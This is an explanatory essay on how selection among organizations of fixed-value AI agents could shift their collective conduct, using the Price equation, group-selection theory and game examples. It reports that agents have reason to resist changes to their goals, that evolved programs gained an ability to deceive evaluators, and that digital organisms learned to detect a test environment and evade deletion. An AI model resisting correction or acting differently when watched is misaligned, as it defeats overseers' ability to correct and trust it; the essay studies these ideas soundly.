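# Selection among organizations made up of AI agents with fixed values

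## What can change when every member's goals are fixed

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps largely on its own, writing code, sending messages or spending money. Agents can form lasting groups with roles, rules for communicating and deciding, and shared records. Such a group is an *organization*, whether it is a firm, a coalition or an institution. *Selection* among organizations happens when some survive, grow or get copied at higher rates than others, so their traits become more common.

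Engineers may one day build AI agents whose goals never change. Organizations made up of these agents could still differ, compete and copy one another. As a result, what the organizations do might change over the years, and might move away from what their members want, even though the members' goals stay the same. Whether this would happen, how fast, and whether the members could prevent it are open questions.

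### Final goals, and why an agent would protect them

An agent's *final goals* are the things it wants for their own sake. Its *instrumental goals*, or subgoals, are the things it wants because they help it get something else. An AI whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi would have reason to want computers and electricity as means to that goal.

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any final goal gives an agent a reason to resist changes to that goal, because the agent is more likely to achieve it if its later self still pursues it. Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, quotes the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's example of a book-loving agent that an arsonist alters so that it enjoys burning books. Its future self would destroy the books it now collects, so the agent has good reason to anticipate such a change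 and guard against it.

The argument covers final goals only. As Bostrom notes, an intelligent agent constantly revises its subgoals as it learns, so two agents with identical final goals but different information can sensibly work in quite different ways. He also lists cases in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals. It might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal, and let others verify the change, to win deals that nobody would otherwise offer it. Or it might discard a part of its goals that is unlikely ever to matter enough to justify the storage it uses.

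An agent that has a reason to protect its goals may still fail to protect them. A *fixed-value agent* is an idealized agent that always succeeds, so its final goals do not change over time or between copies.

Digital minds have some advantages over humans in keeping their values fixed. Humans cannot copy themselves exactly or return to an earlier state of their brains, and Tomasik thinks this partly explains why societies have changed their values despite marriage vows, corporate bylaws and mission statements. But an operator can copy a program bit for bit, or restore last year's version if this year's behaves oddly. If a system also keeps three copies of a file and overwrites any copy that disagrees with the other two, an error survives only if it affects the same place in two copies between checks. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Tomasik quotes, imagines AIs that keep their values in small,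 redundantly stored modules that are unaffected by changes elsewhere in the system.

Goals are harder to preserve through redesign than through copying. An AI that improves itself has to carry its goals over into a mind that works differently, perhaps many times in a row. If each redesign independently has a chance $p$ of corrupting the goals, the chance that they survive $n$ redesigns is $(1-p)^n$. With a billion redesigns and a one-in-a-billion risk at each, the chance is about 37%. If the risk is ten times larger, it falls to about 0.005%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whom Tomasik also quotes, uses this reasoning to argue that an AI would have to prove its changes correct before making them. Tomasik doubts that anyone can supply such proofs for the opaque learning systems that now seem the most likely route to advanced AI.

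### Whether competition would stop shaping values

In his keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, Beren Millidge traced human values to the same Malthusian struggle that produced the complexity of life. It seems natural to expect competition to shape AI values too, with ruthless AIs displacing scrupulous ones.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Why might the future be good?* (2013) that natural selection would not favor some far-sighted systems over others because of their values. He reasoned that anyone who cares about the distant future has reason to survive, gather resources and fend off rivals now, whatever they mean to do with the resources later. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people would therefore expand in much the same way as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. Christiano thought selection would instead favor patience,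 since those who care most about what happens in a thousand years will invest most in influencing it.

A premise of this kind was later called the *strategy-stealing assumption*. It holds that agents with good values can copy any strategy their competitors use, and so suffer no inherent disadvantage. In the talk *Can goodness compete?* (July 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains it with a utilitarian and a machine that wants only paperclips, which behave identically until the end, when the machine makes paperclips. He then lists ways the assumption could fail. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal, some values may spread more easily by persuasion, and an agent that cares little about its successors' values avoids the effort others put into securing theirs.

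That last item is central to a long-running discussion about AI on internet forums, which distinguishes two kinds of future. In one, values become fixed early, either because a single AI outgrows all rivals and preserves its goals, or because a whole economy of AIs learns to build successors that share their makers' values exactly. The result is *lock-in*, in which some goals or institutions are secured for a very long time. In the other, successors never share their makers' values exactly, careless designers expand faster than careful ones, and competition keeps changing which values exist and how much power their holders have.

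Defenders of the early-fixing view answer that, for a superintelligent designer, the effort of checking a successor is negligible compared with the harm of creating an enemy. Their opponents reply that checking gets harder as designers become more capable, because their successors are more capable too, and the disagreement remains unsettled.

Both camps, though, are arguing about the values of agents. Assuming that agents have fixed values grants the early-fixing side most of what it wants, but doesn't settle how selection affects organizations. Christiano's claim covers organizations as well as machines, but only those that are themselves far-sighted, able to expand because expansion is useful and then stop. A firm full of far-sighted agents may not be far-sighted itself. Selection could also favor some ways of working even if it favors no particular values. One commenter on Christiano's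 post raised a similar objection, that stable, far-sighted systems might be too inefficient to survive against other mental or organizational designs.

### How an organization can meet the conditions for selection

Evolution by natural selection needs surprisingly little. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, in what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary:

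1. Individuals in a population differ in form and behavior (variation).
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness).
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations (inheritance).

In a 1985 passage quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Lewontin describes inheritance simply as offspring resembling their parents. For organizations, *inheritance* means that an organization's later self, offshoots or imitators resemble it. Without this resemblance, selection has no lasting effect, because whatever made a firm successful disappears with that firm.

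Selection doesn't require genes. Lewontin notes that cultural inheritance would also work, and that "population" can replace "individual" throughout his argument. Selection doesn't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. By the same logic, AI firms undergo selection if one kind opens branches sooner than another, even if no firm goes bankrupt or competes for customers.

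Organizations with identical members can still differ in their *practices*. These are ways of working, such as a method of dividing tasks or reviewing results, that belong to the organization and can outlast its members or spread without them. In an organization of AI agents, most practices are in the *scaffolding*, which is everything around an AI model that shapes what it does: prompts (written instructions), workflow, memory, tools and the protocols agents use to exchange messages.

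Suppose copies of one agent staff two kinds of firm. In the first, the copy that splits a job into sub-tasks includes the relevant ethical limits in each one, while in the second it often leaves them out. All the copies care about those limits equally, but a copy given a narrow sub-task that doesn't mention a limit may have no way of knowing it applies.

The difference between the two kinds of firm provides variation, and it can arise without any difference in goals. Early customers may have wanted different things, or a shortcut taken under deadline may have stayed in the template. Inheritance is easy because a new branch can start from the parent firm's files, and a rival that gets hold of them can copy them exactly. Very exact copying would also slow the supply of new variants, which selection needs. *Organizational fitness* means the rate at which an organization survives, grows and spawns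 copies, which can differ from how well it does its task. Suppose that shorter instructions make the second kind of firm, which leaves out the limits, cheaper or quicker. It may do worse work by the standards of its own members and still open more branches.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes two roles in biological selection. A replicator makes copies of itself, while an interactor interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole and so causes some replicators to spread faster than others. Here the firm is the interactor and the practice is the replicator. The agents need not be either.

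Lewontin describes a theory of the origin of life that offers a rough precedent. The biochemist Alexander Oparin pictured droplets of mixed molecules that took in material, grew, divided and broke up. On the view Lewontin reports, selection could not act on the single molecules, which could not reproduce, but it could act on the droplets, because some compositions grew faster or lasted longer than others. Firms of identical copies differ in arrangement rather than composition, but in both cases the whole evolves while its parts stay the same.

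When there are few organizations, a practice can spread or vanish by luck, as when a firm fails for reasons unrelated to how it works. Population geneticists call this *random drift*, and it produces change without selection. It is also easy to satisfy the three conditions on paper, but doing so does not show how strong the effect of selection is. Lewontin himself, writing about biology in 1970, found abundant theory about selection above the level of the individual but almost no direct evidence for it, and he thought it remarkable that so many people accepted the idea anyway.

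### Three changes that look alike from outside

Writers usually call unintended change in goals *value drift*. They apply the term both to an agent's goals and to the goals that a society's behavior serves, which conflates three different events.

Members' values may change, so that an agent that cared about an ethical limit in January no longer cares in December. Christiano describes how hiring causes a similar problem in human organizations. A foundation that wants to grow must hire staff who bring their own values, and over time its values drift back toward those of the pool it recruits from. A firm that grows by copying a fixed-value agent does not have this problem.

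Agents with one set of values may come to outnumber or outspend agents with another, even if no agent's values change. Tomasik distinguishes this shift from change in the goals themselves, and it is mostly what he has in mind when he answers a later argument by Christiano. Christiano argues that whoever owns a given share of the world's capital can expect to keep that share once machines do the work. Tomasik replies that this may hold on average, but the actual distribution will move because some investments pay off, others fail, and coalitions take wealth from one another. Hanson makes a similar point in a passage that Tomasik quotes: even AIs with protected values "should still drift due to influence drift and competition."

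Organizations may also change what they do while every member keeps its goals and the mix of goals stays the same. If firms that omit ethical limits open branches faster than firms that include them, a growing share of the economy's work is done without those limits, although every agent still cares about them as much as before. This is *collective drift*, a lasting change in what organizations do that their members did not choose. It can also accompany changes in members' values, but the relevant case for fixed-value agents is the one where it happens without such changes.

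Under that definition, a change counts as drift only if the members did not choose it. If the copies look at a review step, decide that it serves none of their goals and drop it, the organization has changed but has not drifted. Agents who noticed that their firms had begun to ignore a limit would also have a reason to restore it. But they might not notice, and a firm that restored the limit might not be able to keep its place among firms that had not.

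An observer who saw only the behavior could not tell these changes apart. Suppose AI firms respect some limit less often than they did ten years ago. The observer would have to examine individual agents to see whether their goals had changed, then count how many agents hold which goals and how much each group controls. If none of these had changed, the explanation would have to lie in the organizations or their circumstances.

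### Unchanged weights as a stand-in for fixed values

No one has a proven fixed-value agent to experiment on, so the nearest substitute is a language model with unchanged weights. The weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to text. Ordinary use after training doesn't change them, and every copy of the model has the same ones. An experimenter can therefore place copies of one model in two differently organized groups, or alter the scaffolding round by round, and know that different weights didn't cause any difference in the results. Clearing a copy's memory returns it to its starting point. In these respects, the model looks much like a fixed-value agent as defined.

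Fixing a model's weights does not fix its goals, because the same weights behave differently under different prompts. A model prompted to act as a compliance officer may flag a deal that it would push through if prompted to act as a salesman on commission. Prompts are part of the scaffolding, so an organization that changes its practices can temporarily change what its copies are trying to do. In another passage that Tomasik quotes, Hanson observes that small parts that encode values become harder to isolate in large complex systems, because a great many parts influence what the system does. When a language model is used in a long workflow, some of those parts are outside the model, in its instructions and accumulated notes.

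In the two kinds of firm, it can be hard to tell ignorance from a change in goals. If a sub-task merely fails to mention a limit, the copy that carries it out doesn't know about the limit, and its goals may well be intact. With an added instruction that limits do not matter and only the sale counts, the copy may behave like an agent with different goals, which looks more like value drift caused by the scaffolding. An experiment that selects for profitable prompts can produce both, and we can't tell from the profits which has happened.

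A partial check on whether the copies' goals changed is to show a fresh copy of the model the full record of what the organization did. If it objects, that suggests the copies in the organization acted out of ignorance more than from changed goals, though asking for its opinion is itself a prompt and may bias the answer. A change in conduct under unchanged weights is good evidence that fixed weights do not guarantee fixed conduct. This evidence applies to agents with fixed values only to the extent that the new practice changed what the copies knew or which tasks they received, without changing their goals.

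## How selection among organizations works, with a numerical example

### The Price equation

In 1970, George Price published an equation that splits any change in the average of a trait into a part that comes from selection and a part that comes from changes in the things that carry the trait. The equation also applies outside biology. *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution* applies it to online communities, where the trait is how common a cultural practice is in each community.

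Suppose a population consists of firms of equal size. Firm $i$ has a trait $z_i$, such as the share of sub-tasks that it writes the relevant ethical limits into. Over a year, the firm grows by a factor $w_i$, including any branches it opens, and its trait changes by $\Delta z_i$. Let $E$ stand for an average over the firms at the start of the year, and let $\bar w$ and $\bar z$ be the average growth factor and the average trait.

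A firm that grows faster than average makes up a larger share of the population at the end of the year, by a factor of $w_i/\bar w$. The new average trait is therefore $E[w(z+\Delta z)]/\bar w$. Subtracting the old average gives

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{E(wz) - \bar w\,\bar z}{\bar w} + \frac{E(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

The top of the first fraction is the covariance of $w$ and $z$, which is positive when firms with more of the trait tend to grow faster and negative when they tend to grow more slowly. So

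$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{E(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

The covariance part is the *selection term*, which measures the change among organizations that comes from their different growth rates. The other part is the *transmission term*, which measures change within organizations, including any difference between a firm and its branches. It weights each firm's change by its growth, so a change in a fast-growing firm counts for more. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, measures fitness relative to the average, which makes $\bar w$ equal to 1 and removes the division, but the two forms are equivalent.

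The equation can also track the members' values. Let $z$ be how much a firm's agents care about ethical limits. If every firm employs copies of the same agent, $z$ is the same everywhere, so it cannot covary with growth. If the agent's goals are fixed, $\Delta z$ is zero. Both terms vanish, and the average stays where it was. A practice can vary between firms and change within them, so neither term has to vanish for the practice. (If firms employed agents with different fixed values, the selection term could still shift the mix of values. The example below leaves that possibility out.)

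Some biologists find the equation empty because it is true by definition and predicts nothing. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer saying his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison and replies that this is exactly what a child learning the game needs to know. For firms, the equation similarly identifies the two quantities that decide the outcome, but someone has to measure or assume their values.

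### Two kinds of firm over twenty years

This example uses the two kinds of firm described earlier, here called careful and terse. Careful firms write the ethical limits into all their sub-tasks ($z = 1.0$) and do not grow ($w = 1.00$). Terse firms write them into 40% of their sub-tasks ($z = 0.4$) and grow by 10% a year ($w = 1.10$). Each kind starts as half the population, so the averages are $\bar z = 0.700$ and $\bar w = 1.05$.

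The average of $wz$ is $0.5 \times 1.00 \times 1.0 + 0.5 \times 1.10 \times 0.4 = 0.720$. Subtracting $1.05 \times 0.700 = 0.735$ gives a covariance of −0.015, and dividing by 1.05 gives a selection term of about −0.014. No firm has changed its practice, so the transmission term is zero. The average of $z$ therefore falls from 0.700 to 0.686, and after twenty years it is about 0.48.

| Year | Terse firms' share of the population | Average $z$ without repair | Terse firms' $z$ needed to hold the average at 0.700 |
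|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 52% | 0.686 | 0.427 |
| 5 | 62% | 0.630 | 0.514 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.567 | 0.584 |
| 20 | 87% | 0.478 | 0.655 |
| 40 | 98% | 0.413 | 0.693 |

The fall slows because selection reduces the variation it depends on. Gardner shows that the covariance always equals the trait's variance times the slope of the best-fit straight line relating fitness to the trait. Here the slope is −1/6 and the variance starts at 0.09, which gives −0.015 again. By year twenty the variance has dropped to 0.041, and the average is falling by only 0.006 a year. The average cannot fall below 0.4 unless some firm invents a terser template, since selection only changes how common the existing variants are.

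Now suppose agents in the terse firms notice the missing limits and restore some of them during the first year, without slowing the firms down. The transmission term is then $0.5 \times 1.10 \times \Delta z / 1.05$, which cancels the selection term when $\Delta z$ is about 0.027. Raising $z$ from 0.400 to 0.427 in the terse firms is therefore enough to stop the fall that year. The table's last column shows the repair needed in later years. The yearly amount shrinks, but the repair has to continue until the terse firms reach 0.7 themselves, because they eventually make up nearly the whole population.

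The outcome therefore depends on whether repair keeps pace with selection, not on fixed values or selection alone. In this example, a fairly small repair effort is enough. This assumes, generously, that every terse firm repairs and that repairing does not slow its growth.

If terse firms are fast because they leave out limits, a firm that restores them loses its advantage. Suppose half of the terse firms restore every limit and stop growing, and the other half carry on as before. The average immediately rises to 0.85, but the unrepaired firms still grow by 10% a year, and the average is back at 0.700 in under twelve years. A one-time repair by some of the firms delays the fall. Preventing it permanently requires repairing the firms that would otherwise expand, or restraining their growth.

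The covariance shows only that terse firms grow faster, and terseness may not be the cause. They might have been founded in a richer market, in which case they could restore the limits without slowing their growth. The table would look the same in either case until somebody tried restoring them. The transmission term can also be negative, as it would be if each new branch trimmed its parent's template a little further. *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers* describes everything outside the selection term as stochastic, which is too narrow a label for organizations whose members can read their own templates and edit them on purpose.

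### Counting members or counting new groups

Growth of 10% can mean that each terse firm takes on 10% more agents, or that terse firms start one new firm for every ten that exist. Biologists faced the same ambiguity in debates about group selection. John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler separated two senses of the term. In one, a group's fitness is the number of individuals that its members contribute to the next generation, and in the other it is the number of new groups that the group founds. The philosopher Samir Okasha later developed the distinction.

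Counting agents and counting firms can rank organizations differently. Suppose one firm grows from ten agents to a thousand and opens no branches, while another stays at ten agents and opens five branches of ten. The first has grown more in agents, a hundredfold against sixfold, but if each branch counts as a firm, the second has become six firms while the first is still one. The Price equation works with either count. As *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* puts it, the unit of selection is whatever carries the index $i$, so an analyst has to decide what $i$ stands for before calculating anything.

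Counting individuals suits the older debate about altruism, because the trait there belongs to individuals. Gardner explains that the covariance between individuals' traits and their fitness splits into a part between groups and a part within groups. Altruism can spread even if altruists do worse than their selfish neighbors within every group, because groups with many altruists do better. The same covariance also splits into a trait's effect on its bearer and its effect on its bearer's relatives. Gardner concludes that group selection and kin selection, which biologists had treated as rival explanations, describe the same process.

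A firm staffed by identical copies has no such internal contest, because its members have no inherited differences for selection to sort. The differences are between firms, in their practices. A practice can spread because a firm that uses it grows or because that firm starts others. If one terse firm grows until it does most of the economy's work, most of the work will omit the limits without anyone having copied the practice. But small changes can build up across firms only if firms start other firms. For example, a branch might shorten the template, its own branches would start from the shortened version, and one of them might shorten it again.

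### When an organization becomes a unit of selection

Rainey (2023), an evolutionary biologist who studies how single cells came to form multicellular bodies, asks how selection can begin to act on a group as a whole. For this to happen, groups must replicate, vary and leave offspring that resemble them, which are Lewontin's three principles applied to groups. Rainey points out that selection among groups cannot first produce these properties, because groups without them cannot take part in selection. He thinks an outside structure, or *scaffold*, solves this problem by imposing the properties. (His term is unrelated to the scaffolding around an AI model.) The scaffold may be ecological or a set of social rules. Once it is in place, selection favors traits that suit the group, even when they harm its parts.

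Doulcier, Lambert and colleagues (2020) modeled such a scaffold in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of nested Darwinian populations and the emergence of community-level heredity*. In their model, each droplet holds a community of red and blue microbes, and an experimenter wants purple droplets, with equal numbers of each color. The droplets keep the communities separate, and the experimenter decides which droplets replicate. It is harder to make offspring resemble their parents, because a purple droplet seeds each new droplet with a small random sample of cells. That sample may contain too much red by chance, and the faster-growing color then increases its share.

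Doulcier and colleagues simulated 1,000 communities for 10,000 generations. Each community began with 15 cells, and in every generation the model eliminated the 200 communities whose color was furthest from purple and replaced them with offspring of the survivors. When it eliminated communities at random instead, the purple ones disappeared in fewer than ten generations. Under selection for purple, the communities stayed strongly reddish for the first few tens of generations, then their average color moved toward purple and reached it by about generation 7,000. By then the cells' growth and competition rates had evolved so that a community starting with too much red or blue corrected itself as it grew. They call this *developmental correction*, and it means that inheritance at the level of the community had itself evolved.

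*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* gives a simple numerical example. Suppose that at first only one offspring community in ten closely resembles its parent. If a mutation changes how a cell interacts with its neighbors and raises this to one in two, the cell's community leaves far more successful offspring, so the mutation spreads. Selection among groups can therefore improve the inheritance it depends on, as long as something else supplies the starting conditions.

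Most organizations today do not meet the conditions well. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt observes that few firms regularly produce offspring firms, because training people and transferring an organizational structure take a lot of resources. With AI agents, this could take few resources, since a new firm could copy the agents along with the structure and knowledge they hold. Schönfeldt's short conference abstract presents this as a preliminary theoretical result about firms that combine humans with AI and offers no data.

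In a firm made up entirely of AI copies, a new branch would resemble its parent from the start because it begins with the parent's files. The simulated microbes took thousands of generations to acquire this advantage, and they did so by changing their own traits. Agents with fixed values can't change their goals, but their firm can store the same kind of correction in its files, for instance as a check that compares a branch's templates with the originals. A branch might still behave differently from its parent under the same instructions, because it has different customers and has accumulated different notes, so the resemblance in practice needs to be measured.

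### Firms of humans and AIs, and the gap between fitness and performance

Actual firms will mix humans and AI agents for some time. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, extends the Price equation to cover them. He starts from the version that splits selection into a part between groups and a part within them, and uses performance, $\pi$, as the trait. The part within groups then becomes several terms:

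$$\begin{aligned}\bar w\,\Delta\bar\pi ={}& \mathrm{Cov}_g(w^g,\bar\pi^g) + E_g[\mathrm{Cov}(w_h,\pi_h)] + E_g[\mathrm{Cov}(w_{ai},\pi_{ai})]\\ &+ E_g[\mathrm{Cov}(w_h,\pi_{ai})] + E_g[\mathrm{Cov}(w_{ai},\pi_h)]\end{aligned}$$

Here $g$ labels the group, $h$ the humans in it and $ai$ the AI agents. The top line covers selection between groups, among the humans within a group, and among its AIs. A human's fitness might be promotion or a larger budget, and an AI's might be how often the firm deploys it or how much computing power it gets. The bottom line relates the success of each type to the performance of the other. A positive value for $\mathrm{Cov}(w_h,\pi_{ai})$ could mean that the firm gives its best AI tools to successful employees, and a negative value could mean that it gives them to employees who are struggling.

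Harré adds these cross terms without deriving them from the standard equation. Splitting the total covariance by type would instead produce a term for the difference between the average human and the average AI. The cross terms in his formula are zero if every human works equally with every AI, so they measure who works with whom. He leaves open how to measure them with data from real organizations.

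For a firm made up only of identical AI copies, the extension reduces to selection between groups, because there are no humans and the copies do not differ. Harré's version also has no transmission term, so it cannot represent members who repair a practice, which was half of the worked example.

Harré's distinction between fitness and performance carries over to AI firms more directly. He notes that an excellent group may have low fitness because nothing spreads its methods, while a mediocre one expands because it is good at securing resources.

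Harré also models competition between sets of rules, and one example shows how a rule can change conduct without changing anyone's goals. Two players each want as few years in jail as possible. Each gets one year if both cooperate and two if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other gets three years, so each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A new rule then lengthens a defector's sentence by $\lambda$ years for each earlier defection. Once the total penalty exceeds one year, each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

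In the next step, each set of rules becomes more or less common according to its fitness, which Harré takes to be the performance it produces minus the cost of running it. A safeguard that costs a firm 3 units and improves performance by 2 therefore becomes less common, even if it spares outsiders a loss of 50, because the formula omits that loss. Harré is more hopeful, and expects rules that align AI with the wider organization to spread because they raise fitness. But this part of his model calculates fitness from performance, although he warns elsewhere that the two can diverge. Whether alignment is profitable for a firm depends on the particular market.

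### How luck limits selection

These calculations treat growth rates as certain, so they leave out random drift. Gardner separates selection from drift by averaging each firm's fitness over everything that might have happened to it, so that only expected growth counts as selection and the rest is drift. In a small population, drift can have a larger effect than selection.

*Fruit of Preterition*, an essay from the MATS training program for AI safety researchers, uses a standard rule of thumb from population genetics. Selection is effective roughly when

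$$|s|\,N_e \ge 1.$$

Here $s$ is the relative difference in fitness, and $N_e$ is the *effective population size*, the size of an idealized population with the same amount of luck. Terse firms grow 10% faster than careful ones, so $s = 0.10$. With 100 organizations, $N_e s$ is 10 and selection is effective, but with 5 it is 0.5 and the outcome is mostly luck. For selection to be effective, the difference in growth must be at least about 1% among 100 organizations and about 20% among 5.

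The rule comes from a model in which each generation is a random draw of $N_e$ firms. If a practice has share $p$, the draw adds noise with variance of about $p(1-p)/N_e$. Starting from an even split, the typical random swing is 5 percentage points a year with 100 firms and 22 points with 5. Selection in the example adds about 2.4 points a year, which is less than the noise in either case. But selection favors the same practice every year, while the random swings partly cancel. With 100 firms, the total effect of selection exceeds that of noise after four or five years. With 5 firms this would take about ninety years, and one kind of firm would almost certainly have disappeared by chance long before then. If two of the five are terse at the start, the usual approximation gives them about a 52% chance of taking over, compared with 40% if they had no growth advantage.

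The effective number of organizations can be much smaller than the actual number. If one firm does half of an economy's work and 99 others share the rest equally, luck matters about as much as it would among four equal firms. But the model replaces the whole population every generation, so it overstates how much luck can do in one year when firms last for many years. The rule gives an order-of-magnitude estimate.

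Having a small number of organizations therefore does little to protect a practice that the members value. Random drift can remove the careful template even where selection is too weak to do so. A lasting loss that no member chose would still count as collective drift.

*Fruit of Preterition* also shows that the type with the highest average growth need not win in the long run. A tribe can live in gardens that multiply its numbers by 10 in 99% of generations and kill everyone in the other 1%, or on a heath that multiplies them by 1.1 every time. The gardens have a far higher average, but a tribe that stays there eventually dies out. Growth factors multiply over generations, so long-run growth depends on the average of their logarithms. The same reasoning could change the result of the worked example. If a scandal hit all terse firms together about every ten years and removed 58% of them,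 it would cancel nine years of 10% growth. Careful firms would then do as well in the long run, though an observer who watched for only five years would probably conclude that carelessness is an advantage.

### Directions that cost the members nothing

The same essay proposes an account, called *coalitional Darwinism*, of how groups become units of selection. It begins with organisms that gain from cooperating but can also gain by cheating. A group of them can turn into a new individual if it evolves ways to exclude outside cheats, police cheating by its own members and suppress competition among them. Selection then acts on the group, and the members become something like its genome.

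On this account, a group's evolution need not work against its members. Members can usually change in many ways that don't affect their own fitness, and the group can evolve freely in any of those directions. Conflict arises only when a change that helps the group lowers its members' fitness. This claim is weaker than that of traditional group selection, which has to explain how groups overcome the interests of individuals, so it is easier to believe.

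A firm of fixed-value agents can change in ways its members dislike, even if they are indifferent in the essay's sense, which means only that the change doesn't affect their survival or copying. When a terse firm omits ethical limits, for example, its agents may be copied just as often as before, or more often because the firm is growing. The omission then doesn't reduce their fitness, although they care about the limits as much as they ever did.

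Members could resist changes through their own actions. Unlike a cell, which has no opinion about its body, a fixed-value agent that learns what its firm is doing can object or edit the template. That effort appears in the transmission term of the Price equation. Changes should therefore meet the least resistance where members neither lose copies nor notice anything they care about, either because the matter is neutral to them or because no single agent sees enough of the work to judge.

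Policing has limits as well, which the essay puts into a formula. Suppose a part of the group can gain an advantage $s$ for itself by doing $r \times s$ of damage to the whole. The damage can persist when

$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{part}}} \le s \le \frac{1}{r\,N_{\text{whole}}},$$

that is, when selection among the parts can detect the gain but selection among the wholes cannot detect the damage. The parts of a firm could be passages of text that its agents copy from one template to another. With 10,000 templates, 100 firms and $r = 0.5$, the range runs from 0.01% to 2%. A passage that agents copy 1% more often, perhaps because it is short, could spread even though it slows the firm's growth by half a percent.

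All of this is theory. The essay describes its derivations as heuristic and claims only that such effects can exist in principle. It is meant to apply to the circuits inside neural networks, so applying it to firms is a further step that nobody has tested.

### Copies that lock themselves

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) models a population of AI programs that design their successors. Some programs preserve themselves exactly. Each program has fixed probabilities of producing various new programs, which form an endlessly branching tree. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that humans choose to give its descendants.

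Fitness does not necessarily rise in this model. In biology, selection without mutation always raises average fitness or leaves it unchanged, but here a program can design successors that are less fit than itself. Harris gives the example of a single line of programs, each producing one successor, whose fitness falls toward zero. Selection cannot prevent this decline because there are no alternative programs to select.

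He then adds a condition called $\eta$-*locking*, under which every program has a probability of at least $\eta$ of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only locked copies. If there is also an upper limit $f^*$ on the fitness that any program in the tree can reach or approach, average fitness converges to $f^*$, and locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population.

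The proof compares growth rates. Suppose $f^* = 2$ and $\eta = 0.1$, and choose a threshold slightly below 2, say 1.9. Locked copies with fitness above 1.9 multiply by more than 1.9 each generation, because all their descendants are the same. Programs with fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9. Unlocked programs with fitness above 1.9 lose at least a tenth of their offspring to the locked copies, so the unlocked line multiplies by at most $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. The locked copies with fitness above 1.9 therefore outgrow everything else, and the same argument works for any threshold between 1.8 and 2.

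Locked copies resemble fixed-value agents in that neither changes from one copy to the next, but a population of them can still change. In Harris's model, locking lets selection run to completion because it keeps each successful design available until that design has displaced the others. The final population consists of whatever humans rewarded with computing power, which may differ from what they wanted or what the programs valued.

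Under the weaker condition that every program has some chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, average fitness can keep oscillating. If fitness has no upper limit, even locking is not enough, because a new program may be so successful that its offspring outnumber all earlier locked copies, even though most of those offspring are failures.

Harris also considers programs whose fitness is the sum of real capability and an ability to deceive the people who evaluate them. If the two evolve independently, and locking and the upper limit hold, selection drives both to their maximum. He suggests rewarding programs by objective tests instead of human judgment, which would remove the advantage of deceiving people, though he grants that programs could still exploit flaws in the tests. Rainey describes a similar case. The computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop simple self-copying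 programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He moved each mutant to a test environment and deleted it if it copied itself too quickly. Mutants soon evolved that recognized the test environment, paused their copying there, and escaped deletion.

The locking result must be applied to organizations with care, because Harris's model leaves out communication, coalitions and any response to what others are doing. It also rules out combining parts of different designs, whereas firms can borrow a single review step from a rival, and their members can agree to restore a limit that all of them have dropped. If one still treats each firm's template as a program, and supposes that every template has some chance of producing branches that copy it exactly forever, the terse template in the worked example would take over. It would reach 95% of the population after about 31 years, though Harris's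 theorem does not itself give a speed.

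## Whether competition can impose organizations that no member wants

In the worked example, terse firms ended up doing most of the economy's work. Fixed-value agents could see this coming and organize against it, and yet there is an argument that competition might defeat them anyway. It has four steps:

1. A practice that the members of every organization dislike makes an organization grow faster.
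2. An organization that refuses the practice loses share to those that use it.
3. The organizations could all refuse together, but each would gain by breaking the agreement, so joint refusal needs enforcement.
4. Without enforcement the practice spreads, because some organizations adopt it reluctantly and those that refuse shrink. Nobody's values have changed.

### A game between two firms

Suppose two firms share a market of 100 jobs. One firm's agents want to spend its earnings on forests, and the other's want to spend theirs on clinics. All the agents want every job in the market to respect certain ethical limits, whichever firm does it. If both firms keep the limits or both drop them, each gets 50 jobs. If only one drops them, it can charge less and gets 80 jobs.

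Each firm's members gain one point for every job their firm gets and lose a quarter of a point for every job that either firm does without the limits. A firm that drops the limits alone scores 80 − 20 = 60, and its rival scores 20 − 20 = 0. If both drop them, each scores 50 − 25 = 25.

| Forest firm's score, clinic firm's score | Clinic firm keeps the limits | Clinic firm drops them |
|---|---|---|
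| **Forest firm keeps the limits** | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| **Forest firm drops them** | 60, 0 | 25, 25 |

Each firm scores more by dropping the limits, whatever its rival does, so both drop them and get 25 instead of the 50 they would get if both kept them. This happens without any agent making a mistake or changing its goals. It is the prisoner's dilemma, which Harré illustrates with two players facing jail.

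The outcome depends on how much the members dislike working without the limits. If they lose half a point for each job done that way, a firm that drops the limits alone scores 40 instead of the 50 it gets by keeping them. Each firm will then keep the limits if it trusts the other to do the same. If they lose more than 1.5 points per job, both firms keep the limits whatever the other does. Reluctant adoption is therefore a danger mainly for limits that members care about moderately. But even a limit these members would never give up can become less common through selection, because a third firm that drops it by accident or indifference still takes most of the jobs.

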